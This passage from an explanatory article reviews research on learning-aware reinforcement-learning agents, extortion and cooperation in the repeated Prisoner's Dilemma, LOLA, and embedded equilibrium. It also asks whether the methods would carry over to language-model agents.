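| **Slow learning** | Learning-aware agents change their weights after a long series of episodes | The same agents change their weights between episodes |
| **What a slow learner must observe** | Its partner's behaviour over many episodes | Its partner's behaviour within one episode |

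Moves that influence another agent's learning are hard to reward correctly. If a naive agent learns from 100 parallel games, a cooperative move in one game has about a hundredth of the effect on its next update that it would have if that were the only game. But the update affects the naive agent's behaviour in all 100 games. Meulemans and colleagues' method therefore adds up the gradients from the parallel games instead of averaging them, and gives the current episode's rewards a weight of 1/100 so that they don't outweigh the effects on later episodes. When they trained the same network with methods that lacked this correction, the whole group ended up defecting.

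They were also the first to identify how extortion can lead to cooperation. Learning-aware agents extorted naive ones, and two extorters that trained together became cooperative. A group of both learning-aware and naive agents learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. In such a group, no agent changes its weights until the long series ends, so none can observe how its actions affect what another learns.

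The make-up of the group also changes which policies are in equilibrium. When all the agents are learning-aware, unconditional defection is a best response to itself. It stops being one when the group includes naive learners, because an agent can do better by teaching them to cooperate. A developer can therefore remove a bad equilibrium by adding naive learners to the group.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same two forces to explain an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent calculates how a change in its own policy would affect its partner's next few gradient steps, and accounts for this in its own update. LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they looked a few steps ahead, but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. After a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, but after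 many steps it has turned into an ordinary naive learner. Both agents therefore learn only to extort when they look many steps ahead.

The 2024 method also worked in a game less abstract than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents collected apples, which grew faster if someone cleaned a nearby river, and either agent could temporarily freeze the other with a beam. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and used the beam less than agents trained with other methods. Weis and colleagues have so far demonstrated their simpler approach only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

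### Is the cooperation an equilibrium?

Full cooperation in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player could raise its total payoff by 1 by defecting in the last round. Weis and colleagues treat the game as close enough to an endless one for such small networks. If both agents reliably returned cooperation and punished defection, the best deviation would be to defect in the last round, which would gain an average of only 0.01 per round, so the pair would be very close to equilibrium. But to show that the trained agents behave this way, researchers would have to search for the best response to each of them, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for frozen pricing agents. Weis and colleagues do not report such a search.

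They instead connect PPI to a new kind of equilibrium from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers deviating holds the other player's strategy fixed, so both copies defect. In an embedded equilibrium, the player considers what the other player would be doing in a world where it took the other action. It works this out from a probability distribution over possible worlds, which both players know and which describes how their policies depend on each other. If the copies act alike in every such world, each expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and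 0 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

Correlated equilibrium doesn't allow this, because a driver who considers disobeying the referee in Chicken still assumes that the other driver will obey. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some distribution in which the players' policies are independent, but not every embedded equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

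In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent uses its own beliefs about how its policy is related to the others'. These beliefs need to be right only about what actually happens, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that self-predicting agents in a repeated game get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs satisfy a condition like Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth. If the agents all start with the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

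In the paper's example, two copies don't know that they are copies and care only about the current round. With the payoffs that Weis and colleagues use, cooperating is worthwhile for an agent that thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose each agent starts out 10 percent confident that its partner is a copy, and both defect for a while. If an unrelated agent would have defected in all those rounds with probability 0.1, each agent's confidence rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53 percent. Both agents then start cooperating and continue to do so. If their initial confidence is too low compared with the chance that an unrelated agent would defect forever, they never switch.

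Philosophers have long disputed whether it is rational to cooperate for this reason. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so under this theory each copy should defect. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes it is evidence for, and Meulemans and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning for agents that are part of the world they predict. The dispute matters less to a developer who has to install the same policy in both copies, because the copies earn most if that policy is to cooperate, whatever they believe.

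Embedded equilibrium does not seem necessary to explain the cooperation that Weis and colleagues observed. Their agents could influence each other in the ordinary way, because each responded to the other's past moves. The A2C agents also learned to cooperate in the mixed pool, although they did not predict their own actions. The PPI agents did predict their own actions, but they learned to defect when they trained only with each other.

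The formal connection between PPI and embedded equilibrium is also weak. Weis and colleagues prove that if PPI agents predict their games perfectly, their play is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. But perfect prediction covers only what actually happens. For any action that an agent never takes, they assume in the proof that the agent expects the lowest possible reward from then on. Two agents that always cooperated would therefore satisfy the theorem, even though either could gain by defecting, and so would two that always defected. Weis and colleagues also prove that training has points where it could settle, but not that it reaches one.

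### Partners outside the pool

An agent from a mixed pool has practised with many strategies, so it may cope better with a new partner than the pricing agents that lost their high profits after a change of partner. Weis and colleagues did not test this by pairing agents from separate training runs or introducing partners of a different design.

The pool is also less varied than it sounds. All the fixed strategies respond only to the previous round, and most do so fairly randomly. For example, the well-known strategy tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The chance that all five of a random strategy's probabilities fall within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's is one in 100,000. An agent might therefore have little experience of people or programs that follow a clear rule, hold a grudge for ten rounds, or change their approach halfway through.

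Weis and colleagues think their approach could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on very diverse material. They cite two 2025 papers that apply learning-aware methods to language models, *Learning robust social strategies with large language models* and *Opponent shaping in LLM agents*, but did no such experiments themselves. One of their results gives some reason for caution, since their agents stopped cooperating when they knew from the start whom they were facing. Language-model agents may often know this too, for example because a message includes the name of the company that sent it or because they can recognize a partner's model from its writing style.

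The order in which developers train their agents may matter even more. In the mixed pool, all the learners update their weights during the same period, so they can learn to resist an agent that tries to extort them. A frozen agent can no longer resist by updating its weights, and once it is released, a rival can train against it indefinitely. Weis and colleagues showed that a new agent can learn to extort a frozen one that had trained only with fixed strategies. They did not test this on the cooperative agents from the mixed pool. If a new agent could learn to extort those as well, their cooperation would depend on their partners having trained alongside them, and each developer would have an incentive to train last.
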